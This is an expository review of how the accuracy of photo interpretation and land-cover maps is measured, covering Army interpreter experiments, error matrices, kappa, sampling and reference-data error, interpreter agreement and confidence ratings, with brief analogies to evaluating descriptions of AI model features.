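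Brainard and Sadacca (1966), in *Development And Evaluation Of A New Technique For Measuring Image Quality*, described another reference aid, a catalogue for judging the quality of photographs. It held 231 images of varied content and quality. The Army had tested how well 154 interpreters could interpret the images, and each image carried a score based on the results. To rate a new photograph, a user found the catalogue image closest to it in quality and read off the score. The catalogue works much like a selective key, except that the answer is a measurement.

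Birnbaum and colleagues reported that the catalogue gave considerably more valid measures of quality than interpreters' own judgements, even when they averaged the judgements of several people. Interpreters largely agreed about what a good photograph looked like, but the catalogue was a better guide to what people could get out of one. In an earlier study, 18 interpreters ranked three sets of 24 prints by usefulness, and their rankings scored 0.98 on a scale of consistency where 1 is perfect. Birnbaum and colleagues called the work on the catalogue preliminary and wanted to know whether the result would hold for other images.

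### When the request suggests the answer

An interpreter's instructions can also cause errors. Birnbaum and colleagues described interpreters who were asked to "verify the presence of tanks" and reported many tanks where there were none. Others were asked only to report what the image showed, and they reported far fewer.

This result is striking, but the summary gives no numbers, and Castelnovo's more detailed account of the Army's work on suggestion, in the same 1961 set of papers, is less clear-cut. Matched groups drawn from 59 graduates searched the same photographs for the same objects, but one group also received intelligence reports. The reports on a Korean airfield, for example, said that a tank battalion had moved in and that a prisoner had seen 30 or 40 construction machines arrive.

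| Object suggested | Did the group with the reports find more? |
|---|---|
| Hospitals | Yes, throughout the exercise |
| Tanks | Yes for the first 50 minutes, but not significantly by the end of the 75 |
| Vehicles | Only in the middle 5 of the 15 minutes |
| Construction equipment | No |

Castelnovo pointed out that hospitals were the most ambiguous of these objects and the hardest to check. Suggestion may therefore influence interpreters most when the photograph provides little evidence, though one set of exercises can't establish that.

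The Personnel Research Office reported that interpreters who received the suggestions tended to make more correct identifications as well as more false ones. The effect was just as strong when the researchers labelled the source "completely unreliable" and the information "improbable". Interpreters with high course grades were no less suggestible than those with low ones. The office recommended that at least one interpreter work without the intelligence reports, if only at first, where accuracy was essential.

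It also reported signs that asking interpreters to look for a particular object could suggest to them that the object was there. It therefore recommended that the Army consider standard checklists, presumably because a list that is the same for every photograph gives no hint about what is in a particular one. But a checklist could also suggest each object on it.

None of these Army reports describes an experiment that compared interpreters with and without a checklist. In the 1961 tests, everyone worked from a list of permitted object names, so the results can't show what effect the list had. The closest test was of the tactical search pattern, which led interpreters to find more targets but also to report many more that weren't there.

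### Do experts need them?

According to a paper in *Proceedings of Symposium on Remote Sensing and Photo Interpretation*, Vink wrote in 1964 that keys had limited use outside military work, except for people who knew little about the subject and wanted to find things that were fairly easy to identify. A related opinion was that experts got nothing from keys.

The paper's author agreed that someone who knows a subject well can usually get a lot of accurate information from an image without a set procedure, while a beginner who tries this will not learn much. But this does not mean that structure is useless to experts, and the author's own research did not support that conclusion. A structured method is especially useful when the area is large, the same decisions come up repeatedly and the expert has no time to make them all. The expert then designs the procedure and other people carry it out.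 In designing it, the expert first asks whether non-experts can recognise the feature directly. If they can't, the expert looks for something visible that reliably indicates it.

For this purpose, a key only has to make other people good enough, even if it doesn't improve the expert's own work. Maynard had a similar division in mind for factories. He thought that relatively untrained interpreters with keys could tell industrial sites from other kinds of building, and that keys were most valuable for identifying individual processes. He expected keys to be of little help in separating several production lines at one plant. These were a practitioner's untested estimates.

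The error-avoidance training is the best evidence on whether structured aids help experts. It more than halved the false reports of people with at least two years in the field, so it is hard to argue that these aids do nothing for experienced interpreters. It helped inexperienced interpreters more, as the sceptics would expect.

The sceptics' other claim, that keys are mainly for military recognition, remains open because the Army's tests were nearly all about finding and naming military objects. They can't show whether a key to soils would help a soil scientist, or whether an associative key would improve deductions about the ground under a forest. They also provide little evidence about how long any benefit lasts. Birnbaum and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had followed interpreters over months or years, and noted that practice improved performance whatever the training method.

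The Army's results support error keys more strongly than ordinary keys. No measurements have yet answered Young's questions about how much an ordinary key adds and how much of it is correct.

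## How is the accuracy of an interpretation measured?

The Army's researchers calculated accuracy and completeness from three counts: right answers (R), wrong answers (W) and omissions (O).

Accuracy = R / (R + W)

Completeness = R / (R + O)

If a photograph shows twelve vehicles and an interpreter reports ten, of which six are real, then six are right (R), four are wrong (W) and six are omitted (O). Accuracy is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and completeness is 6 out of 12, or 50%.

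Neither ratio includes correct rejections, such as reporting nothing on an empty hillside, because nobody could count all the places on a photograph where there was nothing to report. But a map has a label at every point, so mapmakers could use fuller measures.

### Accuracy falls while completeness rises

Both scores depend on how long the interpreter works. In *Transactions of the Symposium on Photo Interpretation*, Birnbaum described a study from the early 1960s in which interpreters searched high- and low-quality photographs for half an hour. The researchers scored the interpreters' answers after six minutes and again at the end.

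| Photographs | Accuracy, 6 minutes | Accuracy, 30 minutes | Completeness, 6 minutes | Completeness, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 52% | 41% | 11% | 30% |
| Low quality | 43% | 35% | 7% | 20% |

Later answers were less accurate than early ones. If a high-quality photograph held 100 objects to find, these averages would mean about 11 right and 10 wrong answers after six minutes, and about 30 right and 43 wrong after thirty. The last 24 minutes would have added about 19 right answers and 33 wrong ones, an accuracy of 37%. Birnbaum thought that accuracy dropped because interpreters moved on to harder objects, until they had reported everything the photograph could show and any further answers had to be wrong.

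An interpreter who stopped after six minutes would find about a third as many objects as one who kept going, but would look better if judged on accuracy alone.

The study also compared four kinds of print and transparency. Only one of its eight comparisons reached the usual 5% significance level, and Birnbaum was reluctant to believe that result. Even if there were no real differences, eight independent tests would have about a one in three chance of producing at least one significant result. Anyone who scores hundreds of descriptions at once should expect many such false positives.

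### What counts as an omission

To measure completeness, the scorer has to decide what the interpreter should have found. A 1960 paper in *Commissions V, VI and VII (Part 6)* distinguished two kinds of answer key, which are the scorer's lists of correct answers, not interpretation keys. A "ground truth" key listed the objects that were really there. Its drawback, according to the paper, was that the photograph might be too poor to show some of them.

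The researchers therefore made an "expectancy" key for each photographed target. The key listed every object that at least one interpreter had identified correctly, on the assumption that if one person could identify it from the photograph, others could too.

Suppose an airfield has 20 objects on it. A group of interpreters together finds 12, and one member finds 6. That person's completeness is 30% against the ground truth key but 50% against the expectancy key. A commander would want the first figure, which shows how much of the airfield is missing from the report. An instructor might prefer the second, which shows how well the interpreter used the photograph.

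One weakness of the expectancy key is that an object everyone missed doesn't count as an omission. The key also grows with the number of interpreters, because each new person may find something the others didn't, perhaps by a lucky guess. An interpreter who found the same six objects would then get a lower completeness score in a larger group, so comparing completeness between studies that used this method is risky.

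Scores also depend on how specific an answer has to be. The 16 experienced interpreters in *Commissions V, VI and VII (Part 6)* were right 75% of the time when they only had to name a component, such as an aircraft, but 50% of the time when they also had to say what sort it was, such as a bomber. Even this was an easy standard, since they didn't have to give the bomber's weight, say how many engines it had or say whether it was a jet.

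### From a soil map to the error matrix

Young had complained in 1955 that nobody measured what keys achieved. He and Stoeckeler then tested a soil map of about 210 square miles around Bangor, Maine, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Photo Interpretation Mapping* (1956). Interpreters had divided the area into 1,355 patches and used photographs to assign each one a soil type. Field workers then checked the type at 449 places.

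The results went into a table that set the interpreters' soil types against those found in the field. This kind of table is now called an error matrix or confusion matrix. The original had seven soil types, but the principle is easier to see if six of them are combined, leaving only the type coded R and everything else:

| | Field check found R | Field check found another type | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
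| **Interpreted as R** | 58 | 15 | 73 |
| **Interpreted as another type** | 35 | 341 | 376 |
| **Total** | 93 | 356 | 449 |

Three measures come from a table like this:

- Overall accuracy is the share of all checked places with the right label. For R against everything else it is 399 out of 449, or 89%. For all seven types it is 74%, because the interpreters often confused the other types with one another.
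- User's accuracy is the share of claims of a class that are right. For R it is 58 out of 73, or 79%. Someone who uses the map to find R soil needs this figure.
- Producer's accuracy is the share of real cases of a class that were claimed. For R it is 58 out of 93, or 62%. It shows the map's producer how much of the R soil the interpreters caught.

User's accuracy is the Army's accuracy applied to one class, and producer's accuracy is the Army's completeness. Young and Stoeckeler calculated only user's accuracy. They gave odds of 19 to 1 that the true error rate for patches labelled R was between 14% and 34%, which would mean that between 69 and 168 of the 493 R patches had the wrong label before correction. The field workers had to visit the places anyway, so they could have recorded all the data for the table in less than a minute per place.

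Error matrices became common only later. In their 2019 review, *Key Issues in Rigorous Accuracy Assessment of Land Cover Products*, Stehman and Foody found some in crop studies from 1970 and noted that a standard textbook dates the subject to about 1975.

Congalton and Mead (1983), in *A Quantitative Method to Test for Consistency and Correctness in Photointerpretation*, used the matrix to compare interpreters. They gave each interpreter the same photographs, made a separate matrix of each one's answers against the actual ground cover, and used a computer program to test whether the matrices differed significantly. The same test could compare films, seasons or scales. Young and Stoeckeler had wanted this kind of evidence. They had heard experienced interpreters declare that a scale of 1:20,000 was best, or that April photographs were much better than June ones for soils, and regarded these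 as opinions that might or might not be valid.

### The rise of kappa and the case against it

The program that Congalton and Mead used was called KAPPA, after a statistic that became very popular with mapmakers. Kappa was meant to fix a problem with overall accuracy. If 3% of a region has lost its forest, a map that shows no loss anywhere is 97% accurate even though it misses all of the loss.

Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

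κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is overall accuracy, and *p*ₑ is the sum, over all classes, of the share of places that the map assigns to a class multiplied by the share that really belongs to it. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0, which the useless forest map scores, means no more agreement than chance would produce.

For R soil against everything else, *p*ₒ is 0.889. Assigning the 73 R labels at random among the 449 places would still match the field check at about 70% of the places, so *p*ₑ is 0.698. Kappa is (0.889 − 0.698) / (1 − 0.698), or 0.63.

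It isn't clear whether 0.63 is good. In *Statistical Evaluation of Accuracy for Digital Cartographic Data Bases*, Greenland, Socher and Thompson compared digital terrain maps for the US Army with hand-traced maps, and looked for a rule of thumb for judging the scores. As a benchmark, they had the same soil map traced twice, and the two versions had a kappa of 0.967. They compared other scores with the opinions of analysts who had looked at the maps, and concluded that maps became unacceptable below a cutoff somewhere between 0.85 and 0.90. But on the most widely used scale, by Landis and Koch, anything above 0.8 is "almost perfect".

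Foody (1992) argued in *On the Compensation for Chance Agreement in Image Classification Accuracy Assessment* that kappa could overestimate chance agreement. For one classification with 76.6% accuracy, kappa was 0.60, while two alternatives with a more suitable correction for chance both gave about 0.69.

Pontius and Millones (2011) later argued in *Death to Kappa* for abandoning kappa altogether. They examined five versions, some of which Pontius had invented, and called them useless, misleading or flawed for the practical uses they had seen. They proposed splitting the errors into two simpler parts. Quantity disagreement measures how much the map's total amount of each class differs from the correct total. Allocation disagreement covers the remaining errors, which come from putting classes in the wrong places.

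In *Explaining the unsuitability of the kappa coefficient* (2020), Foody examined seven common arguments for using kappa and rejected them all. Some were true of kappa but equally true of simpler measures. For example, one can also calculate a margin of error for overall accuracy. Others were false, including the claim that kappa hardly depends on how common each class is.

The main argument for kappa was that it corrects for chance. Foody replied that a map user has no reason to care why a label is right. Someone who goes looking for marsh and finds it is equally well served whether the mapmaker was skilful or lucky. This seems correct for judging a map. Foody acknowledged that judging the mapmaker's skill is a different task, and luck does matter there.

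Foody also showed that a classification with 95% overall accuracy can have a kappa anywhere from −0.026 to 0.900, depending on how common the classes are and where the errors fall. The lowest value is appropriate, because it comes from a classification that finds none of the rare class and is wrong every time it assigns that class.

Another of Foody's examples has 1,000 cases, of which 42 belong to the rare class. The classification labels 40 of them correctly but also assigns 47 other cases to the rare class. Overall accuracy is 95% and producer's accuracy is about 95% for both classes, yet kappa is just under 0.6, or "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale. Foody considered the classification very accurate and thought the kappa value understated its quality. But user's accuracy for the rare class is only 40 out of 87, or 46%, so more than half of the rare-class labels are wrong.

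The better complaint about kappa is that it doesn't show why a score is low. User's and producer's accuracy show when the problem is false claims. Mapmakers have been slow to act on the criticism. According to a review that Foody cited, half of the relevant studies published after *Death to Kappa* still reported kappa.

### Choosing which places to check

Checking every point on a map would cost too much, so every figure so far depends on which points somebody checked. *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2013) became the standard advice. It divides the work into the sampling design (the rule for choosing the cases), the response design (the rule for deciding the right answer for each), and the analysis.

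Their firmest recommendation was a probability sample. The checker selects cases at random, every part of the map has some chance of selection, and the checker knows that chance for each selected case. Picking places because they are easy to reach or have an obvious land cover breaks this rule. In the Maine soil survey, Young and Stoeckeler broke it by checking places near roads to save time and money, which they admitted was a "questionable departure" from random sampling. Their figures may be right for the whole map, but there is no statistical basis for assuming so, because patches far from a road had no chance of selection.

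A simple random sample can put too few points in a rare class to measure its accuracy well. Olofsson and colleagues worked through an invented map of forest change on which new deforestation covered 2% of the area. They calculated that they needed 641 points, but a sample in proportion to area would have put only about 13 of them in the deforested class. A checker can avoid this problem with a stratified sample, drawing points at random from each map class separately. Olofsson and colleagues put 75 points in each of the two classes where the forest had changed and divided the rest between the two large unchanged classes.

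In this example, user's accuracy for deforestation was 88%, give or take 7 percentage points, and producer's accuracy was 75%, give or take 21. The second margin is much wider because missed deforestation could be anywhere in the two large classes, and the sample included only a few cases of it.

Checkers may also save money by visiting points in clusters, but neighbouring points tend to be alike, so they provide less information than the same number of separate random points. Olofsson and colleagues cited a study of European land cover in which a whole block of 10 by 10 kilometres provided no more information than 25 separate random points.

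### Deciding the right answer

The response design specifies what the checker will examine at each place, what evidence to use, how to turn that evidence into a label and when two labels agree. The evidence should be better than the evidence used to make the map. If it comes from the same images, the checker's labeling has to be more careful. In the forest example, a computer classified the satellite images, and three analysts then inspected the same kind of images by eye, along with sharper ones from Google Earth.

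Olofsson and colleagues recommended making interpretation keys whenever people label the reference data by eye, so that everyone applies the classes in the same way. They also wanted the team to record difficult cases and how it decided them.

The same map can get different accuracy scores depending on what counts as agreement between the map and the checker. Suppose a point contains both open water and marsh, and the checker gives "water" as the primary label and "marsh" as the secondary one. If the map shows marsh there, it is right under a rule that accepts either label and wrong under a rule that accepts only the primary one. Both rules are defensible, but the checker should choose one before seeing the results.

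Stehman and Foody suggested having two or more people independently label a random set of places without knowing how the map classified each place. A checker who knows that a place is mapped as marsh may see marsh there, much as interpreters in the Army's experiments saw the hospitals that intelligence reports had mentioned.

The most recent full guidance comes from a working group of the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites, which coordinates satellite programmes internationally. *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025) keeps the earlier framework and puts more emphasis on planning, openness and the quality of the reference data. It recommends that mapmakers plan the assessment before making the map, set aside at least 30% of the budget for it, and publish the reference data so that others can verify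 the assessment. Many maps are released with an accuracy figure but without the data used to calculate it.

Tyukavina and colleagues compared a map without an accuracy assessment to an untested hypothesis that nobody should use as a source of information. *Strengthening Land Cover Validation*, a protocol by Tsendbazar, Tyukavina and colleagues, repeats this as one of its key messages. Tyukavina and colleagues also warned that a map tested only at the global scale may be much less accurate in a particular country than it is overall.

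Even a good local assessment gives only averages. *Pixel-level validation of land cover maps* (Pustogvar and Thompson, 2025) points out that an error matrix gives no information about the quality of any single pixel. If user's accuracy for marsh is 90%, one marsh label in ten is wrong, but the matrix doesn't show which ones. Similarly, an average score for a whole catalogue of feature descriptions would not show an overseer whether to believe a particular one.

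### A worked example: the marsh

Stratified samples make rare classes easier to check, but figures calculated from their raw counts can be badly misleading. Suppose a map shows marsh on 10% of an area and other land on 90%, and a checker visits 100 random points in each class.

| | Really marsh | Really other land | Points checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mapped as marsh** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Mapped as other land** | 5 | 95 | 100 |

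User's accuracy for marsh is 90%. Producer's accuracy appears to be 90 out of 95, or about 95%, so the map seems to show nearly all the marsh.

The points should be weighted by the area they represent, not equally. The 100 points mapped as marsh represent 10% of the area, so each stands for 0.1%. The 100 other points represent 90%, so each stands for 0.9%. A missed marsh point is one of these other points, so it should count nine times as much as a correctly mapped marsh point.

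To correct this, the checker multiplies each cell's share of the points in its row by the share of the map that the row covers. Correctly mapped marsh is then 10% × 90/100, or 9% of the area, and missed marsh is 90% × 5/100, or 4.5%.

| | Really marsh | Really other land | Share of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mapped as marsh** | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10% |
| **Mapped as other land** | 4.5% | 85.5% | 90% |
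| **Total** | 13.5% | 86.5% | 100% |

The true producer's accuracy is 9 / 13.5, or 67%, meaning the map misses a third of the marsh. Overall accuracy only changes from 92.5% to 94.5%, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

The corrected table also gives a better estimate of how much of the area is marsh, 13.5% rather than the 10% measured on the map. For this reason, Olofsson and colleagues advised against taking areas directly from a map. Pontius and Millones's method splits the 5.5% total error into 3.5% quantity disagreement, because the map has too little marsh, and 2% allocation disagreement, because some of the marsh is in the wrong place.

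The 67% depends heavily on the five missed points. It would have been 77% with three missed points and 59% with seven. The margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way, using the formula from Olofsson and colleagues. If producer's accuracy matters most, the checker should move some of the points from the marsh to the other land.

The Maine survey's real table has this problem too. Its raw counts gave a producer's accuracy of 62% for R soil, but the field workers had checked some types much more heavily than others. Weighting the counts by each type's acreage lowers the figure to about 52%. Neither figure is reliable because of the roadside sampling, but the difference shows how much weighting can matter.

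Stehman and Foody made this point a general criterion that an error matrix should reflect the real proportions of the landscape. If about 4% of a region has changed, a matrix that shows half of it as changed fails this criterion.

The same arithmetic applies directly to model features. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of images, and someone tests its description on 100 active images and 100 inactive ones. The description fits 90 of the active images and 5 of the inactive ones, so about 95% of the test images that fit are active. Outside the test, however, inactive images are 99 times as common as active ones, so only about 15% of all images that fit the description would activate the feature.

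### When the reference data are wrong

Young and Stoeckeler assumed in their calculations that the field check was "the final authority". In many assessments, the authority is another person's interpretation of other photographs. Lunetta, Iiames and colleagues, in *An Assessment of Reference Data Variability Using a "Virtual Field Reference Database"* (2001), complained that reports often treated photo interpretation as completely accurate when using it to check maps made from satellite images. Two of their interpreters had field measurements and photographs taken on the ground, and still disagreed on 9% of 999 sites.

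A few mistakes in the reference data can do much more than make the accuracy figure slightly less precise, as simulations in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024) show. The simulations tested a classification that was 85% accurate for each of two classes, using reference data of varying quality.

In one example, the rare class made up 1% of the cases and the reference data were 86% accurate. Out of 10,000 cases, 100 would truly belong to the rare class, and the reference data would label 86 of them correctly. The reference data would also wrongly assign 14% of the other 9,900 cases, or 1,386, to the rare class. The class would then appear to have 1,472 members, or 14.7% of the total instead of 1%.

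Errors in the reference data also make the classification look less accurate than it is. If the classification's errors are independent of those in the reference data, it assigns 85% of the 86 genuine members (about 73) and 15% of the 1,386 false members (about 208) to the rare class. Its producer's accuracy then appears to be 281 out of 1,472, or 19%, when it is really 85%. Most of the apparent omissions are cases that the classification got right and the reference data got wrong. Reference data that were 95% accurate would raise the apparent figure only to about 26%.

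A checker who knows the error rates of the reference data can calculate the true size of the class. But for a rare class, the checker has to know those rates very precisely. In this example, a checker who thought the reference data mislabelled 13% of the common class, when the actual rate was 14%, would estimate the rare class at 2.4% of cases, more than double the true figure.

Errors are correlated when the map and the reference data tend to be wrong about the same cases. The bias then runs the other way, making the map look better than it is, or even perfect if the two share every mistake. In one of the simulations, the reference data for a map of water missed slightly under 5% of the water and had even fewer false positives, but the map's measured producer's accuracy was still nearly 89%, compared with a true value of 85%.

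Errors in the two sets of labels are likely to be correlated when both sets are based on similar images and signs. If nipa palms look like wild cane from the air, a second interpreter with a sharper photograph may repeat the first one's mistake, and only someone who visits the swamp will notice. Tyukavina and colleagues therefore considered the quality of reference data and their independence from the map more important than their quantity.

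With model features, errors of this kind come from judging whether an image fits the description, not from the activations. If the same model writes the description and judges the images, it may misread the images in the same way both times.

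## What do agreement and confidence among interpreters show?

Good reference data are expensive, and in wartime visiting the ground may be impossible. A commander who can't check a report can still ask whether a second interpreter found the same objects and how sure the interpreters were. In the 1960s, US Army researchers tested how well this agreement and confidence predict accuracy.

### Combining independent reports

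The U.S. Army Personnel Research Office compared teams of two or three with new graduates who worked alone. In some teams the members worked independently, and the researchers combined their reports, either by pooling every identification or by keeping only the ones the members agreed on. Other teams studied the photographs together and filled in a single report.

| How the report was made | Average right answers | Accuracy |
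|---|---|---|
| One interpreter alone | 8 | 16% |
| Independent reports, everything pooled | 15 | 14% |
| Independent reports, agreed answers only | About 4 | 33% |
| One report from a team working together | 10 | 22% |

Pooling all the interpreters' answers produced the most right ones but also kept everyone's mistakes. Keeping only the answers they agreed on doubled accuracy compared with a lone interpreter but halved the number of right answers.

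Agreement helped because most mistakes were made by only one person. If one interpreter mistook a patch of different tone on a road for a vehicle, a second usually didn't, although the second might misread another patch in the same way. Two interpreters were more likely to agree on a real vehicle.

Suppose a photograph contains 20 vehicles and 100 rocks and shadows that look like vehicles. Each interpreter independently reports each vehicle with probability one half and each lookalike with probability one tenth.

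| Rule | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One interpreter | 10 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Either of two | 15 | 19 | 44% | 75% |
| Both of two | 5 | 1 | 83% | 25% |
| At least two of three | 10 | 2.8 | 78% | 50% |

The last rule looks best here. It is nearly as accurate as requiring two interpreters to agree, and it finds as many vehicles as a single interpreter, because a vehicle that one person misses can still get two votes.

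The Army's results fit this pattern. Birnbaum and colleagues reported that three interpreters working independently were considerably more accurate than the average individual, and equally complete. In a test described in *Commissions V, VI and VII (Part 6)*, answers that at least two of three interpreters gave independently were 85% accurate, and completeness rose slightly. Combining the reports of a few highly qualified interpreters brought accuracy close to 100%.

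In one experiment by the Personnel Research Office, interpreters acted as their own second readers by examining the same photographs again after two and a half days. Their reports were correct for 53% of the objects they reported both times, compared with 34% of those they reported only once. This difference did not appear in a similar test on strategic targets.

Whether to pool reports or require agreement depends on how the reports will be used. Birnbaum and colleagues described a commander who has to destroy a target. If ammunition is short, the commander needs accuracy. If ammunition is plentiful and hitting the wrong thing does no harm, completeness matters more. They complained that interpreters often made this choice themselves, without knowing the commander's priorities.

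### Discussion and checking

Interpreters who worked together could lose the independence that made their agreement useful. In an early test in *Commissions V, VI and VII (Part 6)*, three teams of three discussed the photographs and reported only what at least two members accepted. They made as many wrong identifications as before. The paper suggests that this was because teammates put ideas into each other's heads and were reluctant to disagree, and that this might matter most in teams that mixed officers and enlisted men.

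That test had only three teams. The 1962 comparison had 30 cooperating teams, which gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than individuals did. Birnbaum and colleagues later reported that three-person teams working together were more complete than individuals only on difficult photographs, and were no more accurate. Discussion seems to help interpreters find more, while working independently is better for removing mistakes.

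A team can also save time by dividing the photographs and having each member check the other's half. Doten, Cockrell and Sadacca (1966), in *The Use of Teams in Image Interpretation*, tested this arrangement in three experiments with trainees about to graduate. In the first, with 16 pairs, accepting whatever the checker decided gave 84% accuracy and 65% completeness. Accepting only what both members reported gave 92% and 57%. Having the pair discuss their disagreements before the researchers applied the second rule gave 88% and 65%, which looks like a good compromise, although the discussion took extra time.

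The experiment also varied how much the checker knew. Some checkers knew only how many targets their teammate had found on each photograph, while others saw every marked object and its name. Before any discussion, the agreed answers were 56% complete and 95% accurate when checkers had the least information, and 63% complete and 86% accurate when they had the most. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant and may be due to chance, but it is consistent with checkers sometimes accepting a mistake because a teammate had already marked it.

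Checkers also made mistakes. In the second experiment, those who checked everything corrected or removed 40 of the 78 wrong identifications and spoiled only four right ones. They also searched for targets their teammates had missed, which added 58 right identifications and 35 wrong ones. After checking, the reports had many more right identifications and almost as many wrong ones as before. Reviewing only the existing identifications would have made the reports more accurate but would not have found any of the missed targets.

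In the third experiment, another interpreter settled disagreements. Across 12 teams, the answers that two members agreed on were 91% accurate and 40% complete. Adding the disputed answers that the third person supported raised completeness to 45% and lowered accuracy only to 90%. This again shows the benefit of a majority of three, although the third person saw where the others had marked targets and so was not fully independent.

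### Labelling the same place twice

When people label places by eye to check a map, mapmakers need to know how consistent the labels are. In the study by Lunetta and colleagues, the two interpreters disagreed about 9% of the sites. If each site had one correct label, at least one interpreter was wrong about each of those sites, so their average error rate was at least 4.5%. It could have been much higher, because both may have been wrong about sites where they agreed.

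Some projects now plan for repeat labelling from the start. For *An Open Benchmark Dataset for GeoAI Foundation Models for Oil Palm Mapping* (2025), interpreters labelled 4,800 plots in Indonesia from very high-resolution satellite images. The project assigned a quarter of the plots to more than one interpreter to measure agreement. This takes much less work than repeating every plot, and if the repeated plots were chosen at random, the agreement rate should be similar for the rest.

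Other projects use agreement to decide which labels to keep. *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (2023) had at least two people label each point without seeing any map's label for it, and discarded points on which they disagreed. The remaining labels are probably more reliable, but the discarded points are likely to be the hard ones. Suppose a map is right at 95% of 900 easy points and 60% of 100 hard ones. Its real accuracy is 91.5%, but a checker who discards the hard points will report 95%. Discarding points could matter most for a rare class. In the Kenyan sample, only 36 of 573 points were cropland, so losing a few more could noticeably change the result.

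It would be better to keep the doubtful cases and mark them as doubtful. The procedure in *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) would allow this. At each of 385 random points, the interpreter examined a grid of nine smaller points and recorded the class, a confidence level, how far the nine agreed, the images used and the time taken. A user could then calculate accuracy with and without the doubtful points.

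### What "possible" and "probable" meant

Army interpreters normally labelled their confidence in each identification as "positive", "probable" or "possible". The Personnel Research Office found that, on all five of its tests, interpreters were more confident on average about their right answers than their wrong ones. With tactical photographs, "positive" identifications were right 32% of the time and "probable" ones 13%. With strategic photographs, the figures were 71% and 45%.

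So within one set of photographs, answers given with more confidence were more often right, but the same confidence word did not indicate the same accuracy in every set. A factory identification marked "probable" was more likely to be right than a truck identification marked "positive". Splitting the scale into five levels, from "highly positive" to "possible", spread the answers more evenly, but "highly positive" answers on the tactical photographs were still right only 37% of the time.

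Interpreters also differed in how they used the words. When the office asked a small group of them what they meant, one experienced interpreter expected to be right about 85% of the time when writing "possible", while another expected to be right about 20% of the time. Readers of their reports could not have known this.

The researchers therefore switched to numbers. Interpreters wrote 90 beside identifications they expected to be right 90% of the time, 80 for 80%, and so on. They understood the scale easily, and the researchers could use it to measure their errors. Most interpreters were overconfident, and many gave every identification the same number.

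Doten and colleagues tested whether these confidence ratings could be used to choose which answers to check. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.41, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They considered this too weak to rely on without training, but using the ratings still saved some work. When checkers reviewed only identifications rated 80% or lower, they examined 179 of 372, about half, and these included 64 of the 75 wrong ones. With a cutoff of 40%, nearly half of the wrong answers went unchecked.

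Interpreters knew the cutoff in advance and gave lower ratings when it was lower. They may have been trying to make sure someone checked their doubtful answers. If so, the meaning of a confidence score can change once people know how it will be used.

The same interpreters rated how sure they were that they had found every target on a photograph. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with whether they had missed any. They had some sense of which of their claims were doubtful but almost none of what they had overlooked, so confidence scores may help to catch false claims but are a poor guide to omissions.

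### Can interpreters learn to judge their own accuracy?

Thomas and Sadacca (1967), in *Impact of Feedback on Accuracy of Confidence Levels Assigned by Interpreters*, gave 60 trainees three sets of photographs on three successive days. There were four groups of 15, matched on how well their confidence ratings had fitted their results on the first day. Before the second and third sessions, three of the groups received feedback:

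- One group got a summary sheet showing how often they had been right at each confidence level and whether they had been over- or underconfident.
- Another got the sheet together with their marked answers and the photographs.
- A third got the sheet and figures, said to come from earlier classes, in which confidence and accuracy matched fairly well.

The fourth group got no feedback. Each person received an inaccuracy score based on the gap between their stated confidence and actual accuracy. On the first day, all four groups averaged between 39 and 40. Over the next two days, the average was 35.5 with the summary sheet, 41.8 with the marked answers, 32.5 with the class figures and 46.3 with no feedback.

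Scores were worse on the third day than on the second, apparently because the photographs were harder. It would have been difficult to tell that the feedback was helping without the group that received none. But the improvement was modest, and Thomas and Sadacca concluded that two practice sessions were not enough to make the ratings dependable.

Marked answers were the least useful form of feedback, although showing interpreters their own mistakes had reduced errors in the Army's earlier experiment. Thomas and Sadacca suspected that people with their old photographs in front of them paid less attention to the summary. Interpreters may need different exercises to learn how often they are wrong than to learn what a shadow looks like. None of the feedback significantly affected how many targets interpreters found or how many of their answers were right.

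The weaker interpreters were more overconfident, so a reader who trusts the most confident person may be trusting the wrong one. The reader may be able to correct for this using past results. If someone's "90%" answers have been right 60% of the time, the reader can treat the next "90%" as 60%. Birnbaum and colleagues report that a simple linear adjustment of interpreters' estimates worked better than a complicated statistical formula.

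### Choosing what to report

Interpreters need more than reliable probabilities to decide what to report, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Birnbaum and colleagues proposed combining the interpreter's probabilities with a table from the commander showing how much harm each possible report would do, depending on what the object really is. In their hypothetical example, an interpreter thinks an object has a 40% chance of being a tank, 20% a truck, 30% a missile and 10% nothing of military interest.

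| Report | Tank (0.4) | Truck (0.2) | Missile (0.3) | Nothing (0.1) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tank" | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2.3 |
| "Truck" | 3 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 3.2 |
| "Missile" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |
| "Nothing" | 8 | 4 | 14 | 0 | 8.2 |
| "Vehicle" | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3.4 |
| "Weapon" | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3.0 |

The expected cost of a report is the sum of the costs in its row, each multiplied by the probability at the top of its column. For "tank" this is (0 × 0.4) + (2 × 0.2) + (5 × 0.3) + (4 × 0.1) = 2.3. For "missile" it is (2 × 0.4) + (2 × 0.2) + (0 × 0.3) + (5 × 0.1) = 1.7. "Missile" has the lowest expected cost, so the interpreter should report it, even though the object is more likely to be a tank.

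The intelligence officer could also set a maximum acceptable cost. A limit of 2.0 would allow the "missile" report, but a limit of 1.5 would rule out every report, and the interpreters would have to get another opinion or better photographs.

A small change in the probabilities can change the answer. If the chance of a tank were 50% and the chance of a missile 20%, the expected loss would be 1.8 for reporting "tank" and 1.9 for reporting "missile", so the report would change to "tank". An error of ten percentage points is small compared with the overconfidence the Army measured.

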